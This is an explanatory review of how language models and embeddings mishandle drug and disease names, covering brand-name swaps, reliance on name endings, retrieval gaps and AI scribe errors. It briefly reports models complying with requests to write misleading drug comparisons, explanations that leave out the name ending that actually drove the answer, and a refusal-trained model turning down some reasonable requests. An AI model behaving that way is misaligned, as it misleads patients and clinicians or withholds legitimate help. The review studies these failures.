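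Comparing sentences helped but still did worse than GREEN, which also agreed better with radiologists' counts of significant errors (Kendall's tau of 0.445, against 0.336 for the trained embeddings). But GREEN did worse than sentence comparison when the harmless version was a shortened report, apparently because it penalised the omission of normal findings.

GREEN is also much slower than whole-report embeddings. It took about 46 minutes to compare 1,000 pairs of reports on one graphics processor, while the embeddings took nine seconds. Prabhu and colleagues suggest using embeddings for broad searches and a language model or structured checks for selected cases, but they have not yet tested this in practice.

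## Drug names and the shortcuts language models take

An embedding model outputs a list of numbers, which a search or coding program compares with other lists. A large language model that answers questions also turns a drug's name into lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer, but these stay inside the model, and only those from the last layer are used directly to predict the next word. No step in this process compares "Tylenol" with "acetaminophen", so the two names can have quite different lists as long as both lead to the same answers.

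Cosine similarity is a poor test of a language model's internal representations. Researchers instead change the name in a question and see whether the answer changes, or alter the numbers inside the model while it runs. Drug names suit both methods because many drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name, and drugs of the same type often have generic names with the same ending.

### Brand names in exam questions

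*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RABBITS, a test that replaces the generic drug names in medical exam questions with brand names. A question about ibuprofen, for example, could become one about Advil. The right answer stays the same, so a model that treats the two names as equivalent should score equally well on both versions.

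The 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names came from RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's drug vocabulary. Many were unsuitable. Some brands, such as "Today" and "Perform", are also ordinary words, some are for animals, and some are creams that make no sense in a question about an injection. After several rounds of checks by people and software, 525 pairs remained, with one brand for each generic name. Two physicians then removed any question in which swapping the brand and generic names had caused an error or an ambiguity. That left 378 questions from MedQA, which draws on US licensing exams, and 348 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams.

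The table shows the share of questions that seven of the 23 models answered correctly.

| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 75.4% | 74.1% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 75.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
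| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% | 53.4% | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

Gallifant and colleagues report drops of 1% to 10%, averaging 4%. Almost every model did worse with brand names, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance. The drop for any single model is less certain. GPT-4o's four-point drop on MedMCQA was a net loss of 14 questions, and Gemini 1 Pro improved on both sets.

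All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The test also covers only the switch from generic to brand names. Exam questions use brand names so rarely that Gallifant and colleagues found just 29 to replace, too few for a reliable result in the other direction.

### Did the models remember the questions?

Gallifant and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test directly whether the models knew which brand belongs to which drug. The larger models matched over 97% of the pairs correctly, so not knowing the pairs probably doesn't explain their drop.

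They suggest another explanation, that the exam questions had leaked into the models' training data. A model that has memorised a question can answer it correctly without knowing any pharmacology, and an unfamiliar drug name might disrupt its recall. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for sequences of eight words or word fragments from each question, and found matches for 99.2% of the MedQA test questions and 34.1% of the MedMCQA ones.

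The score drops do not fit this explanation well. If changing a name hurts performance most on memorised questions, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, where nearly every question overlaps with Dolma, but they fell more on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that leaks kept the MedQA scores up, perhaps because a model can still recognise a long question after one name has changed. In that case, leaks make the weakness look smaller rather than causing it.

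As further evidence, they tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma. Its score fell by three points on MedMCQA and not at all on MedQA. But it scored only 31.2% on MedQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall and shows little sign that it had memorised the answers. Eight-word overlaps are also a loose criterion for long exam questions, which tend to open with stock phrases about a patient's age and complaint.

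Two other results do suggest that some scores reflect familiarity with the test. GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4o, its much stronger successor, which points to memorised answers or a fault in the scoring. Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical examples) also made one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, more sensitive to the swap. The base model's score fell from 60% to 53%, while that of the better of two fine-tuned versions fell from 85% to 70%. Fine-tuning seemed to add 25 points with the original names but only 17 with brand names, so about a third of the apparent gain depended on the original wording.

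Brand names may also be too rare in the training text. The median generic name occurs about 137,000 times in Dolma, and the median brand name about 700 times. A few hundred mentions could be enough for a model to learn that a brand and a generic name go together, but too few for it to connect the brand with the side effects, doses and patients that an exam question describes. Gallifant and colleagues' data cannot separate this explanation from the effect of leaks.

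### Matching two names without using the match

A later experiment shows more directly that a model can match two names correctly and still write as if they meant different drugs. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 of the RABBITS pairs and asked five models for text that treated the brand and generic versions as different drugs. An example would be a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

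GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the small Llama 3 model complied with 47. The large Llama 3 model did best, but it refused only 21. When the prompt included permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and gave the correct reason. Since a short instruction made such a difference, these two models must already have had the information. They failed because of how they had learned to respond to requests, so better representations of drug names would not have fixed the problem.

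Fine-tuning worked too. After training on 300 such requests, each paired with a suitable refusal, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs absent from those examples, up from 12 before. It also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests.

Brand names matter because patients use them, and models use them more when writing to patients. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined the drugs that models recommended in mental health cases. When a model named sertraline, an antidepressant, it included the brand name Zoloft in 16.5% of answers to clinicians and 35.3% of answers to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant sold as Vyvanse, the shares were 67.1% and 85.0%. The comparison covers only three drugs, but for all three the share was higher in answers to patients.

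A brand name can also influence which product a model recommends. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, those choices substantially raised the cost of the medicines.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

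Generic names contain information about a drug's class that brand names usually lack. The World Health Organization standardises many of the affixes, usually endings, that indicate the class. Names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillin antibiotics, and those ending in "-olol" to beta blockers, which slow the heart. A model could use the ending to answer a question about a drug without having learned anything about that particular drug.

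Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how often this happens. They started with the American Medical Association's list of affixes, which gives an example drug for each, and made three names for each of 653 affixes:

- a real drug, such as ampicillin
- a fake drug with an invented first part and the real ending, such as dimicillin
- a nonsense word in which both parts are invented, such as dimiglimto.

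The researchers searched Google for every fake name to make sure no real drug had it. If a model treats dimicillin as an antibiotic but rejects dimiglimto, the ending must be the reason, because the names are otherwise built alike.

The first task was multiple choice. The question "What is dimicillin?" had four options: the definition that fits the name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The second task was open-ended, with questions such as whether dimicillin is effective for a certain infection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model's answer treated the drug as real, and its judgements matched those of human annotators in 92.3% of 300 cases.

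Mo and colleagues tested three commercial models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) and seven open ones. The open models were Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), two versions of OLMo 3 (7 billion each), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and three medical models (MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3).

Across the models, an invented name was more likely to be accepted as a drug if it had a real drug-name ending. In the multiple-choice task, the larger models, including Llama 3.1 and the two Gemini models, chose the definition that fits the ending more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. Larger models are presumably better at recognising what an ending means, and in this task that made them more likely to be wrong. The effect persisted when the first part of the name was an everyday word, as in "tablecillin". Prompting the models to reason before answering made them reject more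 fake names, but also slightly more real ones.

Mo and colleagues tried each ending with ten invented first parts on two of the open models, and some endings had a more reliable effect than others. The most consistent endings were often those of cancer drugs that block a particular protein, such as PARP inhibitors. The paper describes such endings as few in the main text but as widespread in an appendix.

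### Measuring what each part of a name contributes

Tests with fake names show that an ending can be enough for a model to produce an answer, but not whether the model also relies on the ending when the drug is real. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each real name. They call the first part of a name the stem. Each version has a two-letter label that marks first the stem and then the ending as real (R) or nonsense (N). For ampicillin, RR is the real name, NR is "dimicillin", RN could be "ampiglimto", and NN is "dimiglimto".

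For each version they recorded p, the probability that the model assigns to the right definition in the multiple-choice task, or to "yes" in the open task. The difference p(RR) − p(NN) is the total effect of the real name. Three scores then divide it up:

affix score = (p(NR) − p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

stem score = (p(RN) − p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

holistic score = (p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

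The holistic score measures what appears only when the real stem and the real ending occur together. The three always add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the definition of a penicillin antibiotic a probability of 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin, 0.20 for ampiglimto and 0.10 for dimiglimto. These numbers are made up. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the scores are

- affix: (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75
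- stem: (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125
- holistic: (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125

Three quarters of the effect comes from "-cillin" alone. If dimicillin had scored only 0.20, the affix score would be 0.125 and the holistic score 0.75. The model would then be responding to ampicillin as a whole name, although its answer about ampicillin would be the same.

Mo and colleagues averaged each drug's scores over ten sets of invented parts. They classified the drug by its highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and as mixed otherwise. If the total effect was not reliably above 0.1, they classified the drug as having no signal.

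Computing the scores requires access to a model's probabilities, so they come only from small open models. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each group for OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 and Meditron3, each with about 7 billion parameters.

| Main source of the answer | OLMo, choice | OLMo, open | Qwen, choice | Qwen, open | Meditron, choice | Meditron, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 | 242 | 474 |
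| Ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 | 204 | 39 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 | 152 | 97 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 23 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 20 |

In both tasks, the largest group for OLMo is drugs whose real names had no more reliable an effect than nonsense. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), an account of the study from Ai2, OLMo's developer, puts this group at 51% to 59% of drugs and the group driven by name endings at 12% to 18%. It concludes that OLMo has less knowledge of drugs than its answers suggest.

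That conclusion seems fair for the multiple-choice task, where OLMo chose the right definition for only 20.6% of the no-signal drugs, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The open task is harder to interpret because a "no" can mean that a drug exists but doesn't suit the condition, and a model that says "yes" to everything also shows no signal. The second problem explains Meditron's 474 no-signal drugs, since it treated 83% of them as real but did much the same with nonsense words.

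The percentages also describe the Association's list of examples, not the drugs patients usually take. Of the 653 names, 122 occur fewer than 100 times in OLMo's training text, including 37 that never occur. Ai2 reports that OLMo relied more on a name's ending when the name was rarer in that text. The correlation was weak (−0.21), and Mo and colleagues found it only in the multiple-choice task.

### Drugs that share an ending

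An answer based on the ending of a drug's name can be wrong even for a real drug. Antazoline is an antihistamine used in eye drops for allergies. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation caused by allergy, the model said that it narrows blood vessels but does not treat the allergy itself. That description fits naphazoline, which has the same ending. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means invented names ending in "-azoline" raised the probability of a "yes" more than the real name did.

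OLMo's text about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, included breast cancer trials and results that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Minocycline and zolpidem had high holistic scores, and OLMo did not confuse them with related drugs. Mo and colleagues chose these four cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often such mix-ups happen. The shared ending may also not be the only cause. Some eye drops contain both antazoline and naphazoline, so the two names must often occur together in training text.

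A larger sample shows the same borrowing in answers about fake drugs. Two annotators checked 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real. Of these, 31% contained only claims taken from real drugs, 47% mixed such claims with invented ones, and 21% contained only invented claims. A common error was to present the fake name as another name for a real drug.

A reader of a model's explanation would seldom notice that the drug name's ending had produced the answer. Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their choices for 70 drugs whose scores indicated that the ending drove the answer. Each model chose the right definition for between 51 and 65 of the drugs, but mentioned the ending in only one to three of those answers. Mo and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are rationalisations. The models may also just have been brief, since a pharmacist defining ampicillin would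 not usually mention "-cillin" either.

More seriously, the models often express no doubt when they accept a fake drug as real. In the open task, Gemini 3 Flash expressed any uncertainty in only 1.8% of these answers, compared with 27.1% for OLMo and 33.6% for Meditron.

### What medical fine-tuning changed

Meditron is Qwen2.5 trained further on medical text, so comparing the two models shows what that training did. In the multiple-choice task, Meditron chose the right definition for 88.7% of the drugs it recognised as whole names, compared with 78.8% for Qwen. The number of drugs for which the name's ending drove the answer was almost the same in both models.

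In the open task, fine-tuning seems to have made the models much less able to reject a name. Meditron and HuatuoGPT, another medical version of Qwen2.5, often accepted real, fake and nonsense names alike. Medical training text seldom contains questions about drugs that do not exist, so the models may have learned to treat every unfamiliar name in a medical question as a drug. Together with the Llama 3 results from RABBITS, this suggests that medical fine-tuning can raise a model's exam scores while making it less reliable with drug names. But both results come from small models, and different training data might have avoided the problem.

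### Where the ending takes effect

Mo and colleagues also looked for where in the computation the ending influences the answer. They used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on dimicillin and saved its internal numbers. Then they ran it on dimiglimto, replaced the numbers for one token at one layer with the saved ones, and measured how much the answer moved towards the antibiotic. A large shift means the copied numbers carried information from "-cillin".

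In OLMo, which has 32 layers, the shift was large at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the whole prompt, in later layers. The model apparently computes the drug's class from its name in the early layers and later passes it to the position where it predicts the answer. For ending-driven drugs, copying numbers from the fake name had nearly the same effect as copying them from the real one, but for drugs recognised as whole names, the real name had a larger effect. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

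Mo and colleagues could control much of the ending's influence by shifting the model's internal numbers along a single direction. When they pushed the numbers one way at layer 8, the model switched its answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the fake names for which it had strongly favoured a drug class. Pushing the other way made it accept 76% of the fake names it had rejected. Random directions had almost no effect. In principle, developers could use this to make a model more cautious about unfamiliar names. But the researchers tested the adjustment only on fake names, so it is unknown whether it would also make the model reject real drugs.

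### When a standardised ending misleads

Ai2 itself makes the main counterargument that drug endings often carry real information, so using them is not necessarily a fault. Pharmacists learn the same endings for this reason. A drug approved after a model's training ended cannot be in its training text, so the ending may be the model's only clue to what the drug does.

The accuracy figures support this for questions about a drug's class. OLMo chose the right definition for 74.2% of ending-driven drugs and 76.3% of drugs recognised as whole names, and Qwen did so for 80.1% and 78.8%. In the open task, which asks about a specific use, both models did better on whole-name drugs, OLMo by 11 points and Qwen by 3.

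A drug name's ending is misleading when the question is about something that drugs with that ending do not share. Antazoline and naphazoline have different effects, and seliciclib has not had the trials that its relatives have. The ending also misleads when the name is misspelled or invented, because "-cillin" suggests an antibiotic whether or not the drug exists. Most brand names lack these endings. Tenormin, for example, is a brand name for atenolol but does not have the "-olol" that marks a beta blocker. Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic names with brand names, which removes this clue and may explain part of the drop in RABBITS scores, though nobody appears to have tested this.

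Prescribers need to know more than a drug's class. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) compared how well models could identify the diseases a drug treats and the conditions in which it is dangerous. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on uses but only 5.0 on dangers, where it stayed close to chance. Rayeed and colleagues attribute this to the training text, because Wikipedia articles and research abstracts name a drug's uses about twice as often as its dangers. Giving the models the official US drug label raised accuracy on dangers by 15.8 points when the label stated the relevant fact.

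### New Snow Tablets

The names of traditional Chinese medicines mislead models in a different way, because they contain ordinary words. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, five of which specialise in Chinese medicine, about the ingredients of 220 medicines from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia.

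No model could reliably list the medicines' ingredients. One specialised model listed saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten. When a medicine's name didn't indicate its ingredients, models listed common herbs instead. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but the same model listed it for 153. Xinnaojian Tablets contain only tea leaves, but a second specialised model listed ten other ingredients and answered no when asked whether the tablets consisted of tea leaves.

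Li and colleagues also showed the models lists of ingredients and asked whether each was correct. Half of the lists were correct, and in the other half the researchers had replaced 50% of the ingredients. Four models answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. The best, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 70.9%. It never accepted an incorrect list but rejected more than half of the correct ones.

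Looking up the medicine helped a great deal. One of the models that had always answered "yes" scored 82.3% once a search program supplied the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia. It accepted all 110 correct lists and rejected 71 of the 110 false ones. The pharmacopoeia was also the source of the right answers, so in the other 39 cases either the search missed the entry or the model failed to compare the two lists properly. All eight models were small or already old in 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the experiment shows that retrieval does not guarantee a correct check.

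### Stronger models

For the strongest commercial models, whose developers do not provide the probabilities that the affix scores require, the evidence consists of their answers alone.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models handle new drug names better. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models in several languages on the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, while medical models and small open models did poorly.

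Models can also accept an invented drug name that doesn't end like a real one. *Drug or Pokémon?* (2026), by Henry, Smith and colleagues, examined whether language models recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues report that some models took Pokémon names for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Pokémon names do not follow the naming rules for drugs, so the surrounding list must have been enough to mislead the models. A simple warning may reduce such errors. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which chatbots confidently explained made-up diseases, symptoms and tests, but did so much less often after researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt.

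The most practical test of recent models is *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Indian prescriptions usually show only the brand name, so the models had to supply the active ingredient. Each model read every prescription three times, for 600 readings per model. Somil and colleagues counted every wrong ingredient and every drug a model listed that was not on the page.

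| Model | Invented drugs and wrong ingredients | Average per reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.74 |

Most of these errors were wrong ingredients for drugs that were on the prescription. The counts are not error rates, because a prescription can list several drugs, and Muse Spark's count is lower partly because it left more fields blank. Somil and colleagues, who work for an AI company, attribute the wrong ingredients mainly to gaps in the models' knowledge. Bad handwriting probably contributed too, since a model that misreads a brand name can give the ingredient of a different drug. A test with typed brand names would separate the two causes. The current results show that strong 2026 models often give the wrong ingredient for a handwritten brand name, but not how often the cause is a gap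 in knowledge rather than a misreading.

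## From a wrong match to an unreliable clinical system

Whether an error in an embedding or a language model affects a patient depends on what the system does next and whether anyone notices. The table compares the main errors from the experiments so far.

| Error | Example | What the user sees | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses a synonym | A search for "stroke" skips a note that mentions only "cerebrovascular accident" | An answer with nothing visibly wrong | Someone who already knows what the record contains |
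| The system accepts a different disease | Coding software records type 1 diabetes as type 2 | A wrong code | Someone who compares the code with the note |
| A language model misreads a name | A model describes antazoline as if it were naphazoline | A fluent description of the wrong drug | Someone who knows the drug or looks it up |

A missed synonym is the hardest of these to notice, because it leaves the user nothing to check.

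### How a missed passage disappears

Suppose a doctor asks a retrieval-augmented system whether a patient has ever had a stroke, and the only evidence is an old note that says "CVA", short for cerebrovascular accident. The search passes the ten most similar passages to a language model, but the note ranks 14th, so the model never receives it. The ten passages might cover headaches, a brain scan and blood pressure, so the model cites them and answers that the record shows no history of stroke. The citations are real, so the doctor would have to search again in different words to discover the omission.

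In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured what happens at each of these steps. They used 100 questions from real patients and 100 exam-style cases, and listed the 1,924 facts that good answers to them must contain. MedCPT, the medical search model, retrieved 16 passages per question from a collection of medical texts. Medical experts found that for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only 40.7% of the necessary facts.

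GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 then answered every question with and without the passages. The table shows the share of necessary facts in their answers.

| Necessary facts | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with passages | Llama alone | Llama with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the evidence, model cited it | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Search found the evidence, model did not cite it | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
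| Search did not find the evidence | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed the evidence for a fact, both models were less likely to mention that fact than when they answered without a search. The share of these facts that Llama mentioned fell by 7.3 percentage points. It apparently left out facts it knew because the retrieved passages were about something else.

The references gave readers little warning. GPT-4o listed about five per answer, but only 41.3% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant.

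Kim and colleagues did not separate missed synonyms from other causes, such as a collection that lacked the fact. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026. But the questions were about general medicine, where a model can fill gaps with knowledge from its training. It can't do that for a stroke that appears only in one patient's record.

Ideally, the model would decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls answering anyway "abstention failure". Its examples of invented content include a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the retrieved text.

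*EHR-RAG* (2026), a system for searching patient records, has the model check whether the evidence covers the clinical question. If it does not, the model writes a new query of at most 15 words that differs from all earlier ones. A second query for "cerebrovascular accident" might well find the old note in the example. But the model writes a second query only if it rates the evidence as insufficient, and it could mistakenly accept ten passages about headaches and scans as enough.

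### Why a wrong code is easier to catch

Coding software's output is easier for a reviewer to check. If the software proposes the code for type 2 diabetes and the note says type 1, a human coder can compare the two. Software can make this kind of comparison too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. The title of their companion paper on what clinical notes leave out, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, suggests that AI checkers are less reliable at detecting omissions.

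The coder loses this advantage if the software misses a diagnosis entirely, because then there is no code to check and only a full reading of the note would reveal the gap. The contrast between search and coding is also based on how the work is organised, and does not show how many wrong codes busy coders catch. When researchers use embeddings to grade a language model, there may be no reviewer, since readers usually see only the average score.

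### Do similarity scores predict performance?

Most tests of medical embeddings are intrinsic, meaning they examine the embeddings themselves, for example by comparing similarity scores with experts' ratings. Task-based tests measure how well a system performs a task when it uses the embeddings. In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on four sets of word embeddings.

The table's two ratings columns show correlations with experts' judgements. The search column shows a measure of ranking quality, and the other columns show F1 scores.

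| Training text | MayoSRS ratings | Minnesota ratings | Finding fractures in radiology reports | Smoking status | Search for articles | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 0.412 | 0.440 | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.250 | 0.789 |
| Biomedical articles | 0.300 | 0.404 | 0.942 | 0.867 | 0.249 | 0.788 |
| Wikipedia and news (GloVe) | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.950 | 0.884 | 0.249 | 0.787 |
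| Google News | 0.084 | 0.154 | 0.823 | 0.897 | 0.238 | 0.790 |
| No embeddings | – | – | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.249 | 0.760 |

Embeddings from clinical notes matched the experts best, but agreement with experts predicted little about performance on the tasks. The Google News set had the lowest correlation with the experts on the Minnesota list, yet it came within 0.003 of the best score on smoking status and was marginally ahead on drug interactions. Wang and colleagues attribute the drug result to the importance of ordinary words, such as "interact", which matters most in "Acarbose may interact with metformin".

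The way each task used the embeddings probably explains more. For fractures, smoking and drug interactions, a program learned from labelled examples which numbers in the embeddings were useful, so it could ignore misleading ones. The search experiment relied directly on similarity, adding the five words nearest to each query word. The words added for "male" included "female" and "lady". None of the four sets of embeddings clearly improved on the original queries, and all four did slightly worse on two of the four measures.

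Poor similarity scores should therefore matter most when software acts on them directly, for example by picking the nearest code or the top ten passages. Newer results are consistent with this. The choice of embedding model clearly affected accuracy in the OntologyAligner tests, which used embeddings to pick the shortlist. In Essen, much better search barely changed a language model's final answers.

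### The 2021 synonym test

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether models that find disease and chemical names in research articles still work when the names change. They used the UMLS to replace these names with their closest alternatives, such as "stomach tumor" for "stomach neoplasm", and ran the models again.

Replacing medical terms with synonyms lowered the F1 scores of two biomedical BERT models, BioBERT and BlueBERT, by an average of 30.8% of their original value. On one collection of articles, BioBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.770 for chemicals and from 0.863 to 0.366 for diseases. Araujo and colleagues suggest that scores for diseases fell more because the new disease names looked less like the old ones. For example, "arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder", whereas "morphine" became "morphine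 sulfate". Typing errors lowered scores more than synonyms did, by an average of 43.1% when one letter in each medical word was replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard.

Training on text with swapped names fixed most of this. BioBERT's score on the swapped diseases rose to 0.819, and its score on the original text fell only from 0.863 to 0.840. But the replacement names in the training and test texts came from the same source, so the model might do worse with names from elsewhere. The task also required a model only to recognise "heart conduction disorder" as a disease, not to identify which one.

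These models are now old. In later tests, the Nvidia model in CliniQ and the language models in the brand-name test each lost only about four points. The tasks differ too much to measure progress, but no recent result shows a drop as large as the one in 2021.

### One question in seven formats

A system can also be sensitive to changes that do not involve medical terms. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on the same medical exam questions in seven formats. One was the original multiple-choice question and another had no answer options. The other five moved the right answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong answers, or replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options".

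| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 75.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 55.1% | 8.9% |
| Med42 (medical version of Llama 3) | 58.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.6% | 6.3% |
| MedGemma (medical version of Gemma 3) | 52.1% | 3.3% |

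GPT-5-mini answered 58.0% of questions correctly in all seven formats. That figure would be 84.4% if the model failed on the same questions in every format, and about 30% (0.844⁷) if its errors fell on questions at random. The actual result is roughly halfway between, so some questions were too hard for the model, while its success on others depended on the format.

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training does not make models more reliable, but their results are mixed. Med42 did better than the model it started from, while MedGemma and a medical version of Phi did worse.

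They describe the formats as equivalent in meaning, but it is arguably harder to pick out three wrong answers or recognise that no option is right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial ones had a low limit on reasoning, so current models would probably do better.

*ReMedQA* shows that average accuracy can hide how much a model depends on the way a question is presented. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the questions, three of the models still chose the right option about 35% to 50% of the time in most formats, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The paper did not examine embeddings, and it left synonym swaps to future work.

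### Confused terms outside the laboratory

In the best-known confusion of medical names, a 2024 Google research paper on its Med-Gemini models included a brain scan report with an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". No such body part exists. The term mixes the names of the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that the error went unnoticed until a neurologist, Bryan Moore, pointed it out.

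Google first called the error a typo, then said that "basilar" was a common transcription error for "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. Similar internal representations could have contributed, since the two names share letters and both appear in reports about strokes, but nobody has shown that they did, and Google's explanation is simpler. Tangermann, in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part*, judged that the error probably put no patients in danger.

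Errors in systems that doctors already use have mostly involved AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's procurement agency gave vendors two simulated recordings, and 12 of the 20 products it approved recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The audit does not identify a technical cause.

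The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe replaced a drug with another with a similar name. Another recorded "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves, as "demyelination". The second error resembles the failures of embedding models on negation, but a scribe can drop a word while transcribing or summarising without comparing any embeddings.

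Clinicians report similar problems. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from users in a large US hospital system and found that transcription errors posed the greatest risks when they involved medication and treatment. They could not estimate the overall risk. According to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

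None of these reports links an error or patient harm to embeddings. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a missed passage doesn't produce an odd phrase that a neurologist or patient could notice. Investigators would need to know which passages the software retrieved and which it missed.

The most direct evidence that embeddings can lead to wrong clinical text comes from an experiment with images. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) examined a system that finds an earlier chest X-ray with a similar image embedding and gives its report to a model as an example for writing the new report. For 24 of 28 normal X-rays, the search found an abnormal one, and the model then copied the abnormal findings into the new report, often word for word. The embeddings mainly reflected the patient's anatomy and how the image was taken, which can be nearly the same in healthy and sick patients.

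### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and embedding search together | Exact names that embeddings miss, and synonyms that keywords miss | In CliniQ, the combination found drugs across all patients better than keywords alone | Slightly worse results for abbreviations and implied diagnoses |
| Terminology lookup | Synonyms on an official list | In CliniQ, UMLS terms helped keyword search with synonyms but barely with abbreviations | Regular updates, and no help with local shorthand |
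| Synonym-swap tests before release | Results that depend on which name the user chooses | Swaps exposed a 31% drop in 2021, and training on them removed most of it | Clinicians' time to remove unsuitable swaps |
| A "no match" option | Terms with no correct concept to choose | In one SNOMED CT test, 9.66% of cases had no correct candidate | Refusals in cases the system could have answered |
| Human review | Errors that are visible in the output | Reviewers missed errors in several reported cases | Staff time |

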